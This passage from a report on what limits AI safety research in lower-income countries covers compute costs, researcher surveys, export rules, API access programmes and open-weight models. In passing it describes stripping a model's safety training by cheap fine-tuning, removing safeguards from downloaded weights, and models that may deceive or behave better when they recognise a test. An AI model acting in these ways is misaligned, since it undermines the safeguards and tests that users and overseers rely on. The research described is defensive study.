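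Latency, the delay before a distant computer responds, hardly matters for most research. In a study by Babasanmi and Chavula, cited by Manouan and colleagues, a signal typically took 74 to 84 milliseconds to travel from Africa to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud regions and back, compared with 12 to 15 milliseconds in Europe and North America. Sending the Swahili study's 400 requests one after another would take less than half a minute longer from Africa. The delay would matter more in a test of a voice assistant, where a pause changes how people use it.

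A slow or unreliable connection is a bigger nuisance. Qhala, a Kenyan company building a language model for African languages, rents compute outside Africa. Its staff do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. Transferring large collections of speech recordings can take a long time, but a small study of text needs little bandwidth. The rented computer downloads the model, so the researcher's connection carries only the requests and answers. Downloading a 16-gigabyte model to a local machine at 10 megabits a second would take more than three and a half hours.

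People without an internet connection can't rent computing power remotely. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites figures from the UN's telecommunications agency that 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% of people in Africa have internet access, compared with 67% worldwide. These figures cover whole populations, including many rural areas, and most people with the training to do AI research probably have some access. Lack of access is more likely to keep people from getting that training.

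Power cuts are a reason to rent computing abroad rather than use a local machine. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* describes blackouts as a daily reality in much of West and Central Africa, with more stable power in North Africa and Kenya. If the power fails during training on a local machine without a backup supply, the researcher loses all progress since the last save. A rented machine abroad keeps running, and the researcher can reconnect later.

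### Whether local data centres would be cheaper

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, uses a trade model of 85 countries to examine whether lower-income countries with cheap electricity can offer cheap compute. The model starts from the cost of producing compute in each country, which depends on hardware, electricity and the data centre. It then adds the costs of delivering compute to buyers in other countries. Latency makes a distant service less valuable, and buyers who distrust a country's government or laws treat its compute as if it were more expensive.

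Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the cost of a unit of compute, and its price is much the same everywhere. If a GPU-hour costs $2.00 to produce, only about 20 cents of that depends on local electricity and facilities. Production costs in the model therefore differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. For example, one country might produce a GPU-hour for $2.00 and another for $2.30. If distrust makes buyers treat the first country's service as 20% more expensive, its effective price is $2.40 and they buy from the second.

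Finance has a similar effect. Lokshin calculates that a cost of capital ten percentage points above a large Western cloud company's adds about $0.29 to a local operator's cost per GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in the model, after a correction for energy subsidies, but has just five megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more foreign investment, although their costs are in the middle of the range.

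Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional credibility, which includes stable regulation, enforceable data rules, dependable power contracts and access to finance. Differences in production cost are small enough that other costs could easily cancel out the advantage of cheap power, which supports part of this conclusion. The importance of trust is less certain because it depends on how large a penalty the model assigns to distrust. Some countries have also attracted large projects despite such obstacles. In Armenia, for example, a $4 billion investment is to provide 50,000 GPUs.

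The model is about exports, but it also implies that if hardware costs the same everywhere, researchers are unlikely to find a data centre in their own country much cheaper than one abroad. The extra $0.29 per GPU-hour for finance would add $58 to the cost of the 200 GPU-hours of retraining. A local operator could still be the better choice if it accepted mobile money, charged in local currency or could legally process sensitive data.

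For a government or funder, renting may also be cheaper than building. Renting the 7 million GPU-hours in the UNDP coalition's estimate would cost about $19 million at $2.74 each, while the coalition proposes investing $150 million to meet that demand. The investment would presumably provide computing for several years, which would narrow the difference in cost, but only if the machines are heavily used.

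### Training a model in Brazil or Mexico

A country might want to train its own language model instead of testing or adapting someone else's. In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) estimate what this would cost in Brazil and Mexico, both upper-middle-income countries. They consider a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and estimate that training it would take 3 × 10^24 calculations, less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

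They divide this total by the number of calculations each GPU can perform in the time available, assuming it runs at 55% of its maximum speed. This gives about 350 H100s for 90 days or 210 for 150 days. Buying and powering them would cost about $14 million for the 90-day schedule and $8 million for the 150-day one. With A100s, which are cheaper but much slower, the range is $19 million to $32 million. Electricity is at most about 2% of the total cost, which is consistent with Lokshin's finding that hardware accounts for most of the cost.

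These figures are probably too low because they cover hardware and electricity but not staff, training data, buildings or failed attempts. Malagon and colleagues also say that Brazil charges a 16% import duty on GPUs, yet their totals for Brazil and Mexico are almost identical. Including the duty would add about $2 million to Brazil's 90-day estimate.

The assumption about speed matters more. The 90-day plan uses about 750,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported that its official training run cost $5.6 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, which implies 2.8 million GPU-hours on chips similar to the H100. If a Brazilian or Mexican team needed as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek, it would have to use nearly four times as many GPUs as planned to finish in 90 days. This would cost about $50 million, just below the $52 million that Malagon and colleagues set as the most a government could reasonably spend.

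A national project of this size still looks possible for a large middle-income country, though renting would be cheaper for a single run. At the October 2026 price, 2.8 million GPU-hours would cost about $7.7 million. Few safety researchers need to train a model from scratch, and the same amount would pay for 14,000 projects like the 200-hour follow-up.

### Export rules

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it widened the rules in 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published much broader rules, the AI diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other rivals remained largely cut off. Malagon and colleagues use the framework's ceiling of 50,000 GPUs per country, and Manouan and colleagues describe most African countries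 as restricted by the framework.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the framework, the US Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rules and would not enforce them. Older licensing rules stayed in place for China and several dozen other countries, some of them lower-income. The framework's ceiling would have mattered little for research anyway, since the largest plan for Brazil or Mexico needs about 2,200 GPUs.

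A licence requirement for exporting chips to China does not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US government was considering restrictions on cloud services for Chinese AI developers. Such restrictions are not aimed at users like a Kenyan university renting a few hundred GPU-hours.

Limits of this kind could still affect what researchers can rent. A new data centre in a lower-income country might need Chinese customers to rent its GPUs, and would be harder to pay for without them. At the end of 2024, Chinese companies ran 19 AI computing hubs outside China, 16 of them with Nvidia chips. If these companies cannot get newer Nvidia chips, researchers who rent from them may have to use older hardware or switch to an American provider.

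## What surveys say holds researchers back

Surveys, interviews and records of what researchers use provide most of the evidence on whether a lack of compute is what stops people from doing research, or whether they would still be held back by a lack of training, data or salary if they had enough compute. Data centre counts and rental prices show only how much compute is available and what it costs.

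### The 5% figure

Advocates of more compute for Africa often say that only 5% of the continent's AI talent has the computing power it needs. Tsado and Lee (2024) published the figure in a guest post on the UNDP's website, *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, so it is their claim and not the agency's finding. Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which has worked on plans to install GPUs in Africa, and Celina Lee founded Zindi, an online platform where data scientists compete to solve problems with AI.

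They looked at how 11,000 Zindi members got their compute:

| Share of members | Rough number | Compute they used |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | GPUs at their workplace, as much as they need if they cover the electricity |
| 4% | 440 | Rented GPUs, with most able to afford only about $1,000 a month |
| 95% | 10,450 | A laptop without a GPU, or Google's free Colab service |

The sample represents people who enter data-science competitions, not African AI researchers in general. Barraza's *A Workforce of 85,000 International Data Scientists* describes Zindi's members as a mix of students and professionals. A student practising on a small dataset may never need a GPU. Tsado and Lee do not say how they chose the 11,000 people in the sample or how many of them had tried to get more compute.

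In the data, about 5% of these members had GPUs at work or paid to use them. The share with enough compute for their needs could be higher, because some members on laptops may need nothing more, or lower, because Tsado and Lee count everyone who rents GPUs as having access, including those on tight budgets.

TechCabal's *Africa's AI builders are already here* (2026) gives a very similar figure, "less than 5%", and credits it to TechCabal's own 2025 report on African technology. This would help confirm the Zindi figure if it came from a new sample, but it may be the same figure repeated.

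Tsado and Lee's examples of what compute costs also look wrong, or at least incomplete. They write that $1,000 a month pays for about two hours a day on an A100, which is about $17 an hour. In another example, a startup spends $5,000 a month for five hours a day, or about $33 an hour. An H100, which is newer and faster, rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. Prices can change a lot in two years, but that does not explain why the A100 costs twice as much per hour in one example as in the other.

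They may have had machines with several GPUs in mind. At $4.17 per GPU per hour, a machine with four GPUs costs about $17 an hour and one with eight costs about $33, so both examples would make sense. That rate is also plausible for an A100 from a large cloud company in 2024.

The difference matters for the members who rent. If a single GPU cost $17 an hour, $1,000 a month would buy about 60 GPU-hours, and the 200 hours of retraining in the Swahili study would take more than three months' budget. At $4.17 an hour, it buys 240 GPU-hours, enough to do the retraining every month. The higher price also makes renting look worse in Tsado and Lee's comparison of cloud credits with installed machines. A smaller error in that comparison is the total for ten startups spending $5,000 a month for two years, which should be $1.2 million, not $1 million.

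### African institutions

In *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*, Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) surveyed institutions instead of individuals for the Nairobi-based Science for Africa Foundation. They received 118 submissions from 28 countries in March and April 2026 and kept the 67 that were complete and consistent enough to use. The most submissions came from Kenya, Ethiopia, Uganda and South Africa. On average, the institutions scored 40.1% for readiness to do scientific computing.

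The 40% is a weighted average of scores on multiple-choice questions, not the share of the compute they needed that institutions had. A representative of each institution answered the questions, each worth zero to three points, and Korir and colleagues gave the most weight to ordinary processors and GPUs. On the question about GPU numbers, an institution with one to seven GPUs gets one point, and full marks require at least 64. A university with four good GPUs would therefore get one point out of three, even though that hardware is ample for the Swahili study.

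Another question is how long researchers wait to use the institution's processors. The lowest-scoring answer is that people rarely use the machines, and the highest-scoring is that waits exceed three days and requests are often rejected. Heavy use may well indicate an experienced institution, but this scoring means that a shortage of compute can raise the readiness score.

The answers are also self-reported, and representatives may have wanted to look capable or in need of funding. Recruitment was through the foundation's mailing lists, related networks and LinkedIn, and most respondents worked on health or climate. Korir and colleagues therefore use the results to give a general picture, not to rank institutions.

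The country scores are even less informative. They range from only about 35% to 50%, partly because Korir and colleagues adjusted for small samples by adding five imaginary average responses to each country. If a country's only respondent scored 70%, its published score would be about 45%. The adjustment is sensible with so few responses, but it may make countries look more alike than they are.

The lowest-scoring areas were GPUs, ordinary processors, software and network connections. Korir and colleagues conclude that hardware is only part of the problem, because a GPU is of little use unless somebody can install it, keep its software working and share out time on it. Many institutions lacked people experienced in running groups of GPUs, even where they had the hardware. Few had specialist programmers to support researchers, and many relied on improvised ways of managing code and data. Buying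 machines can also take so long that a grant expires before they arrive.

The poor network scores surprised Korir and colleagues, because about 38 national research networks operate in Africa and have invested heavily in fast connections. They suspect the problem is mostly on campus, where firewalls, unreliable internal networks or bandwidth limits keep researchers from using the fast external connection. The survey asked about firewalls and usable bandwidth but did not trace where connections slowed down, so this explanation is partly a guess.

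Nine participants discussed the findings online in May 2026 and broadly agreed that the shortages were connected. They had received an early draft of the paper beforehand, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

Low scores in several areas also don't show which one is the binding constraint. A funder could find out by giving some universities GPUs and others a system administrator, then comparing how much research each group produces. The survey is most relevant to machines that universities own. Someone in Nairobi who rents a GPU in Ireland still needs a working internet connection and some knowledge of the software, but not a campus machine room or an administrator.

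In a smaller survey of 212 respondents from a Nigerian bioinformatics community, 24.5% named a lack of training or knowledge as their top challenge when using the field's software, and 23.1% named a lack of resources or equipment, a difference of about three people. Seun Olufemi reported the results in the online publication Upstream in 2026. The community runs workshops, so it probably attracts people who already feel they need training.

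### The Georgetown survey

The strongest survey evidence that compute is not the main obstacle comes from a rich country. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States, conducted for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, mostly in June 2022. Less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 researchers on its contact lists replied, so respondents may not be typical.

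Of the respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. A question about extra funding comes closer than these ratings to measuring what researchers lack. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute and a similar share would spend the money on data.

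Respondents also abandoned or turned down projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked compute, and the heaviest users of compute worried most about the future.

We can learn little from these results about countries with far less compute, because what people need most depends on what they already have. Suppose a study takes 200 GPU-hours and one month of a researcher's time. A team in the United States with 2,000 GPU-hours and five months of researchers' time can finish five studies, and more compute would not let it finish a sixth. A Kenyan team with the same researcher time but only 200 GPU-hours can finish one. It could finish all five with 800 more GPU-hours, but hiring another researcher would not help. Both teams could truthfully answer that talent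 was essential to their success.

Most of the American academics were closer to the first team, since 82% used machines on their own premises. Gelles and colleagues also drew their contacts from people who had published at leading AI venues or held AI jobs in industry. Their sample would therefore exclude anyone who had done neither because they lacked compute, and there are probably more such people in countries with less of it. Some respondents had avoided the problem through their choice of projects. One wanted more compute but deliberately picked work that did not depend on it, and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects.

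The survey is also old for this field. Most respondents answered five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, many researchers have moved to larger models, while others now use models through an API and need no GPU of their own. It is therefore hard to say whether compute would matter more or less to American researchers today.

### Interviews in Bangladesh

Interviews in Bangladesh, a lower-middle-income country, suggest that a shortage of compute can cause a shortage of talent, whereas surveys that ask people to choose between the two treat them as separate shortages. *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on 59 interviews with 25 undergraduates, nine faculty members and 25 people working in industry. The students and faculty came from five programmes at four prominent universities.

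One student could derive the mathematics of neural networks by hand but had never trained a model or worked with a real dataset. A junior developer who had learned on personal laptops and never used a GPU missed a deadline at work. Such a person would need both a course and machines to practise on, so 200 GPU-hours alone would not be enough.

Faculty members described several obstacles. One said that the managers who allocate funds often come from outside computer science and do not see why GPUs matter, and that older, more influential departments get priority for money and space. Teachers had little formal training in recent methods and taught themselves from free courses. Changing a syllabus could take months or years because it needed several approvals. Private universities generally had better equipment than public ones.

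Getting help from experienced people was also difficult. Students said places in research groups often depended on connections and first-year grades. One woman said news of internships usually spread through men's WhatsApp groups.

None of the five programmes had a dedicated course on AI ethics, which is directly relevant to safety. A senior manager described a recent graduate who built a system to score school essays for a government project. The graduate used real student data without consent, and the system put rural students at a disadvantage and leaked personal information. More compute would not have prevented these problems. However, this is one manager's account, and students on the five programmes may have learned about privacy elsewhere.

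Sultana and colleagues chose participants for their relevant experience, so the interviews cannot show how common these problems are. They report only about six hours of recordings, although 59 interviews of at least 45 minutes would take more than 44 hours, so much of the evidence presumably comes from field notes. The interviews are more useful for showing how one shortage leads to another than for measuring the shortages.

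### Compute and published research

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much compute researchers used for published work on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers and analysed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but the average was 46 because a few projects used far more.

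Some African universities could provide four GPUs, if one project can use them all. But published papers often understate how many GPUs a project needed. Hao and colleagues were able to compare the number of GPUs mentioned in a paper with the number its first author reported using for 140 papers. In 65 cases, the first author reported using more. Some authors explained that they had run experiments they left out of the final version.

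The questionnaire recorded what authors had used, not what had held them back. It covered only finished, publicly available papers, so a researcher who gave up for lack of a GPU could not take part. Hao and colleagues did compare accepted and rejected papers at one conference. The rejected papers used slightly less compute on average, but the two groups largely overlapped.

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language technology conferences to see whether papers that used more computing power had more influence. For each paper that gave enough detail, they calculated computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs by their maximum speed.

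Between 2020 and 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure accounted for 84% to 90% of the total computing power each year but received 27% to 32% of the citations. After allowing for topic, year, conference and team size, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. The difference is small, and part of it could come from other advantages of well-equipped teams.

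This is good evidence against judging research by the size of its equipment, but weak evidence about access. All the papers came from people who had enough compute to get published, and fewer than four in ten gave both the type and number of GPUs. The measure also ignores how long the GPUs ran, so an hour on eight GPUs counts the same as a month. A first GPU could still determine whether a researcher publishes at all, even if a tenth adds few citations. Citations are also a poor guide to a paper's value for safety, since a report of a dangerous flaw in Swahili could matter a great deal to Kenyan users and attract little attention from other researchers.

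Chen and colleagues add that a researcher who uses a model through an API may report having no GPUs but still depend on a lot of the provider's compute. For these researchers, the constraint may be the cost of access or the provider's terms.

### Surveys of safety researchers

There seems to be no published survey of what holds back safety researchers in lower-income countries. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The questions covered the researchers' backgrounds, personalities and views, but not their access to compute. An online appeal, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, asked about compute, but no results seem to be public.

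The closest substitute for a survey of these researchers comes from employers. MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It reported that a major bottleneck for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. Even organisations with money could not take on many juniors, so they looked for people who needed little guidance. They relied heavily on their own experience of working with a candidate or on recommendations from researchers they trusted.

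That way of hiring probably makes entry harder for somebody in Dhaka or Nairobi who has never met those researchers. But MATS Research spoke to employers and funders, and its account does not cover lower-income countries separately. These employers would not know about people who never applied because they lacked compute. MATS Research also has an interest in the finding, since its fellowships give junior researchers the supervised experience that employers want.

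*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) is aimed more directly at researchers in lower-income countries. It describes them as working with limited compute, few labelled examples and many languages. Its proposals include methods that need less compute because they adjust only a small part of a model, and safety data that local communities help create. Because it is a research agenda rather than a survey, it cannot show which of these problems is most common.

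A useful survey would ask safety researchers in several lower-income countries Georgetown's question about a doubled budget. It would also need to reach people who tried to enter the field and gave up.

### Which shortage binds for whom

Whether compute or supervision holds back a student with a laptop and Colab depends on the project. The student could probably run the first test in the Swahili study on the free service. Designing the test and finding reviewers would be harder, so supervision is the more likely constraint. Retraining the model would take far more compute than the free hours provide, so even a well-supervised student could not do it without paying for more.

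Researchers with $1,000 a month could rent about 365 GPU-hours at the October 2026 price. For small safety studies, they are more likely to run short of data, colleagues or money for salaries than of GPU time. Their position is closer to that of Georgetown's respondents, though nobody has surveyed them with the same questions.

In universities that already own a few GPUs, staff and software may be the main constraint. Korir and colleagues' results suggest this, especially where machines sit idle because nobody can run them. Where researchers wait several days for a turn, more hardware would help sooner than more staff or software. For teams that want to train large models from scratch, compute is likely to be the main constraint almost everywhere, since even in the United States the heaviest compute users were the most worried about it.

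Testing for harms in local languages needs little compute but a lot of time from skilled people. None of these surveys measured whether a lack of paid time prevents such work, but the costs of the Swahili study suggest that it often would. If so, a grant of only GPU-hours would mainly help people who already had a salary and a supervisor.

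## Which AI models safety researchers can examine

Besides funding, supervision and computing time, safety researchers need a model to examine, and its developer decides how much of it outsiders can see. Researchers who use a model through an API cannot see its internal calculations, but anyone who can download its parameters, also called weights, can. The developer's staff and a few invited outsiders can examine unreleased versions, including unfinished ones.

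| Access | A safety question it allows | A safety question it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Does the model refuse dangerous requests less often in Swahili than in English? | When it complies in Swahili, is a warning signal missing inside the model, or present without leading to a refusal? |
| Downloadable weights | Which of those two explanations is right? | Will the developer's next model have the same problem? |
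| Internal versions before release | At what stage of training did the problem appear? | What goes wrong when nurses in Nairobi use the finished product? |

To choose between the two explanations, the researcher would record the model's internal activity as it processes each request in both languages. If a pattern that usually comes before a refusal is missing when the request is in Swahili, more Swahili safety training might help. Recording this activity takes little more compute than running the model, so the obstacle with a closed model is getting the developer's permission.

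### Free credits and their conditions

Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, both offer researchers free API credits. The table gives Anthropic's terms as of May 2026 (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*) and OpenAI's current terms (*Researcher Access Program FAQ*). The last row covers free ChatGPT accounts for academics, on the terms that took effect on 23 November 2026 (*ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*).

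| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Duration and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API credits | AI safety researchers in countries where Claude is available | $1,000, rarely more | No expiry date given; researchers can reapply after a significant time |
| OpenAI's API credits | Members of universities, research organisations and nonprofits that do research, in supported countries | Up to $1,000 | 12 months with no extension; researchers can apply again |
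| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers at eligible institutions in supported countries, with recent publications | Three ChatGPT Plus accounts | Up to 12 months |

A budget of $1,000 is plenty for simple tests. Providers charge by the token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. If each of the Swahili study's 400 answers is 500 tokens long and a provider charges $50 per million tokens, the answers cost $10.

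The conditions are more likely to be a problem. OpenAI's affiliation rule excludes a graduate who tests chatbots independently, although OpenAI says it is especially interested in researchers with limited financial and institutional resources. The ChatGPT accounts favour people with established careers. OpenAI limited them to universities with a high level of research activity when it announced them in July 2026, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

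OpenAI reviews applications for credits every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue them, so an applicant who just misses a review waits about four months. Anthropic reviews applications monthly but receives thousands of them and does not reply to applicants it rejects. OpenAI also requires some users to register a payment card before they can send requests faster. The $5 hold on the card is temporary, but a researcher without a suitable card faces the same problem as when renting GPUs.

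Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's credits cover unreleased models, and Anthropic's do not cover retraining. Anthropic's programme page lists no limits on publishing results, while OpenAI tells applicants to read its separate sharing and publication policy. Both companies hold recipients to their ordinary usage policies, which is a problem for researchers who need to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic can exempt researchers who already work closely with one of its employees, but a researcher in Dhaka is less likely to know an employee than one in San Francisco. It directs others who study jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) to a bug bounty.

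None of these programmes reserves money for lower-income countries. VentureBeat reported that in 2024 OpenAI set aside $1 million in credits for developers in such countries, an average of about $7,300 for each of the 137 countries VentureBeat counted.

### Unsupported countries and restricted models

Researchers in unsupported countries cannot use these programmes. OpenAI offers its API in most lower-income countries, but not in China, Iran, Cuba or Syria, among others, and it may block accounts used from unsupported countries. As of April 2026, the list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* was shorter and left out 13 countries that OpenAI supports, all of them lower-income: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen.

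Ethiopia's absence matters most for African research, since Ethiopian institutions were among the most frequent respondents to Korir and colleagues' survey. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks. It focuses on companies that governments such as China's can force to share data, a concern that does not obviously apply to a university in Addis Ababa.

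Even in supported countries, developers reserve some models for selected partners. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed. A researcher in Nairobi could therefore test how reliably Fable 5 refused to help with a cyberattack, but not how much damage the model could do if the refusals failed, which they would also need to know to judge the risk.

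Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology and financial firms. In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Since October, other security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of vetted access (Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners. These arrangements are for cybersecurity work, so a university team wanting to study whether a model deceives its users might not qualify.

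Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own non-American staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for all customers. By 27 June it had permission to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026)). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order did not single out lower-income countries, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But anyone studying Fable 5 lost access to it for nearly three weeks and could not have known whether it would return.

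### One researcher's experience

A 2025 Brookings essay on African safety research argues that relying on "open-access AI" leaves African researchers vulnerable to decisions by developers and the countries where they are based. The essay uses the term for every form of model-sharing, from APIs to downloadable weights, and points out that in each case the developer alone decides what to share and with whom. One of its main examples of government control, the Biden administration's AI diffusion framework, no longer applies, but the June order supports the general point.

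The essay's only direct evidence about access requests is a January 2025 interview with Sienka Dounia, an African researcher who works on technical AI alignment. Dounia said that one challenge was scepticism when asking for access to models. The essay does not report which developers Dounia approached, how many requests met with scepticism, or whether any succeeded.

Dounia's account is plausible, but one interview cannot show whether African researchers fare worse than others. Thousands of people apply to Anthropic each month, so many researchers in rich countries must also get no reply. A fair way to test for a difference would be to send developers equally good proposals from universities in Nairobi and Boston and compare the replies, as economists have done with job applications.

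Brookings suggests that African researchers could improve their chances of getting access to developers' models by specialising in tests that developers need and cannot easily do themselves, such as tests in African languages. This would give developers a reason to grant access, though they would still decide whether to do so.

### The open-weight paradox

Downloadable, or "open-weight", models avoid many of these problems. A researcher can often get one without having to persuade the developer, and no company or government can switch off a copy on somebody's own computer. But anyone else can download the model too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that these benefits and risks are inseparable. Most countries cannot train advanced models, so open-weight models are one of their main routes to AI they can adapt and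 control. But the same weights let people remove a model's safeguards and run it unsupervised.

Gomes concludes that restricting open weights could make the world less safe unless people have a supervised alternative, because those who lose access would turn to foreign providers, unofficial tools or smuggled chips, where nobody can see what they are doing. Restriction also would not stop people from compromising closed models that they can retrain. In an experiment Gomes cites, Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI had never published, by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's API for less than $0.20. Many companies sell the ability to retrain their models.

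The comparison is imperfect because the developer of a closed model can stop the attack after release, even though both kinds of model are vulnerable to it. OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers upload, close their accounts and improve its defences. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do any of this to the copies people have downloaded.

Gomes's evidence that restrictions lead people to carry on in secret is also indirect. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither example concerns restrictions on model weights. They show that some people evade rules, but not how many would do so if developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, or how many of those people would be dangerous.

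Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips instead. Secure hardware would keep a signed record of large training runs, and an international body with a role like the IAEA's would oversee the system. Gomes accepts that older chips without this hardware would stay in use for years, and that the plan needs the cooperation of a few manufacturers. A more serious gap is that the rule would record only training runs above some amount of compute, although Gomes says the most dangerous changes to a model need almost none. Someone could remove a small model's safeguards in a few minutes and leave no record.

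The case for publishing the weights of small models is still strong. These models are very useful to researchers with little money, and releasing another adds little danger when many similar ones are already available. The case is weaker for a model that would give attackers an ability they cannot get elsewhere, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. Giving researchers in more countries supervised access to such a model would be safer than publishing its weights.

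### How far behind open models are

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These are gaps in ability, and two models with equal scores can still have different safety problems.

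The leading open models are also expensive to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them would cost about $69 an hour at the October 2026 price of an H100. Compressing the parameters to a quarter of their size would reduce this to seven GPUs and $19 an hour, but the compressed model might behave differently. Most researchers in lower-income countries would have to use a smaller model or pay a company to host the large one, and hosting brings back some of the dependence that open weights avoid.

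### What small models can teach

Small open models are good enough for some serious safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents, which can carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments, to try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models with two to seven billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, complying with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, meaning giving way to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours.

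Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on the small model and shared the result with the others. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five safety tests, using the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test, where 1 is perfect, has made half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across all the tests, which is zero if any test shows no progress, so they could not succeed by improving the model on a single test. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

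The best-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved the model on a safety test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner work.

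Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could learn from failed attempts, while the humans submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, some of which would have been high by luck.

The findings may not apply to the strongest systems, for several reasons. All ten problems already had tests, whereas a more capable model may have problems that nobody has thought to test for. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so each experiment would take far longer than the study's half-hour training runs. Strong models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Nobody checked whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training on other tasks.

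Chen and colleagues tried their approach once on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its safety training. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for the model and raised its safety score to 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that some of the approach carries over to stronger models. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because it requires access to Anthropic's internal versions.

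Small models are therefore best for inventing and comparing methods. A Kenyan team could use a two-billion-parameter model to develop a low-compute method for improving refusals in Swahili, then publish it for developers to try on larger models. The team would need to add its own checks in Swahili, because the study's checks were in English and could have missed a method that ruined a model's Swahili.

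### What different studies cost

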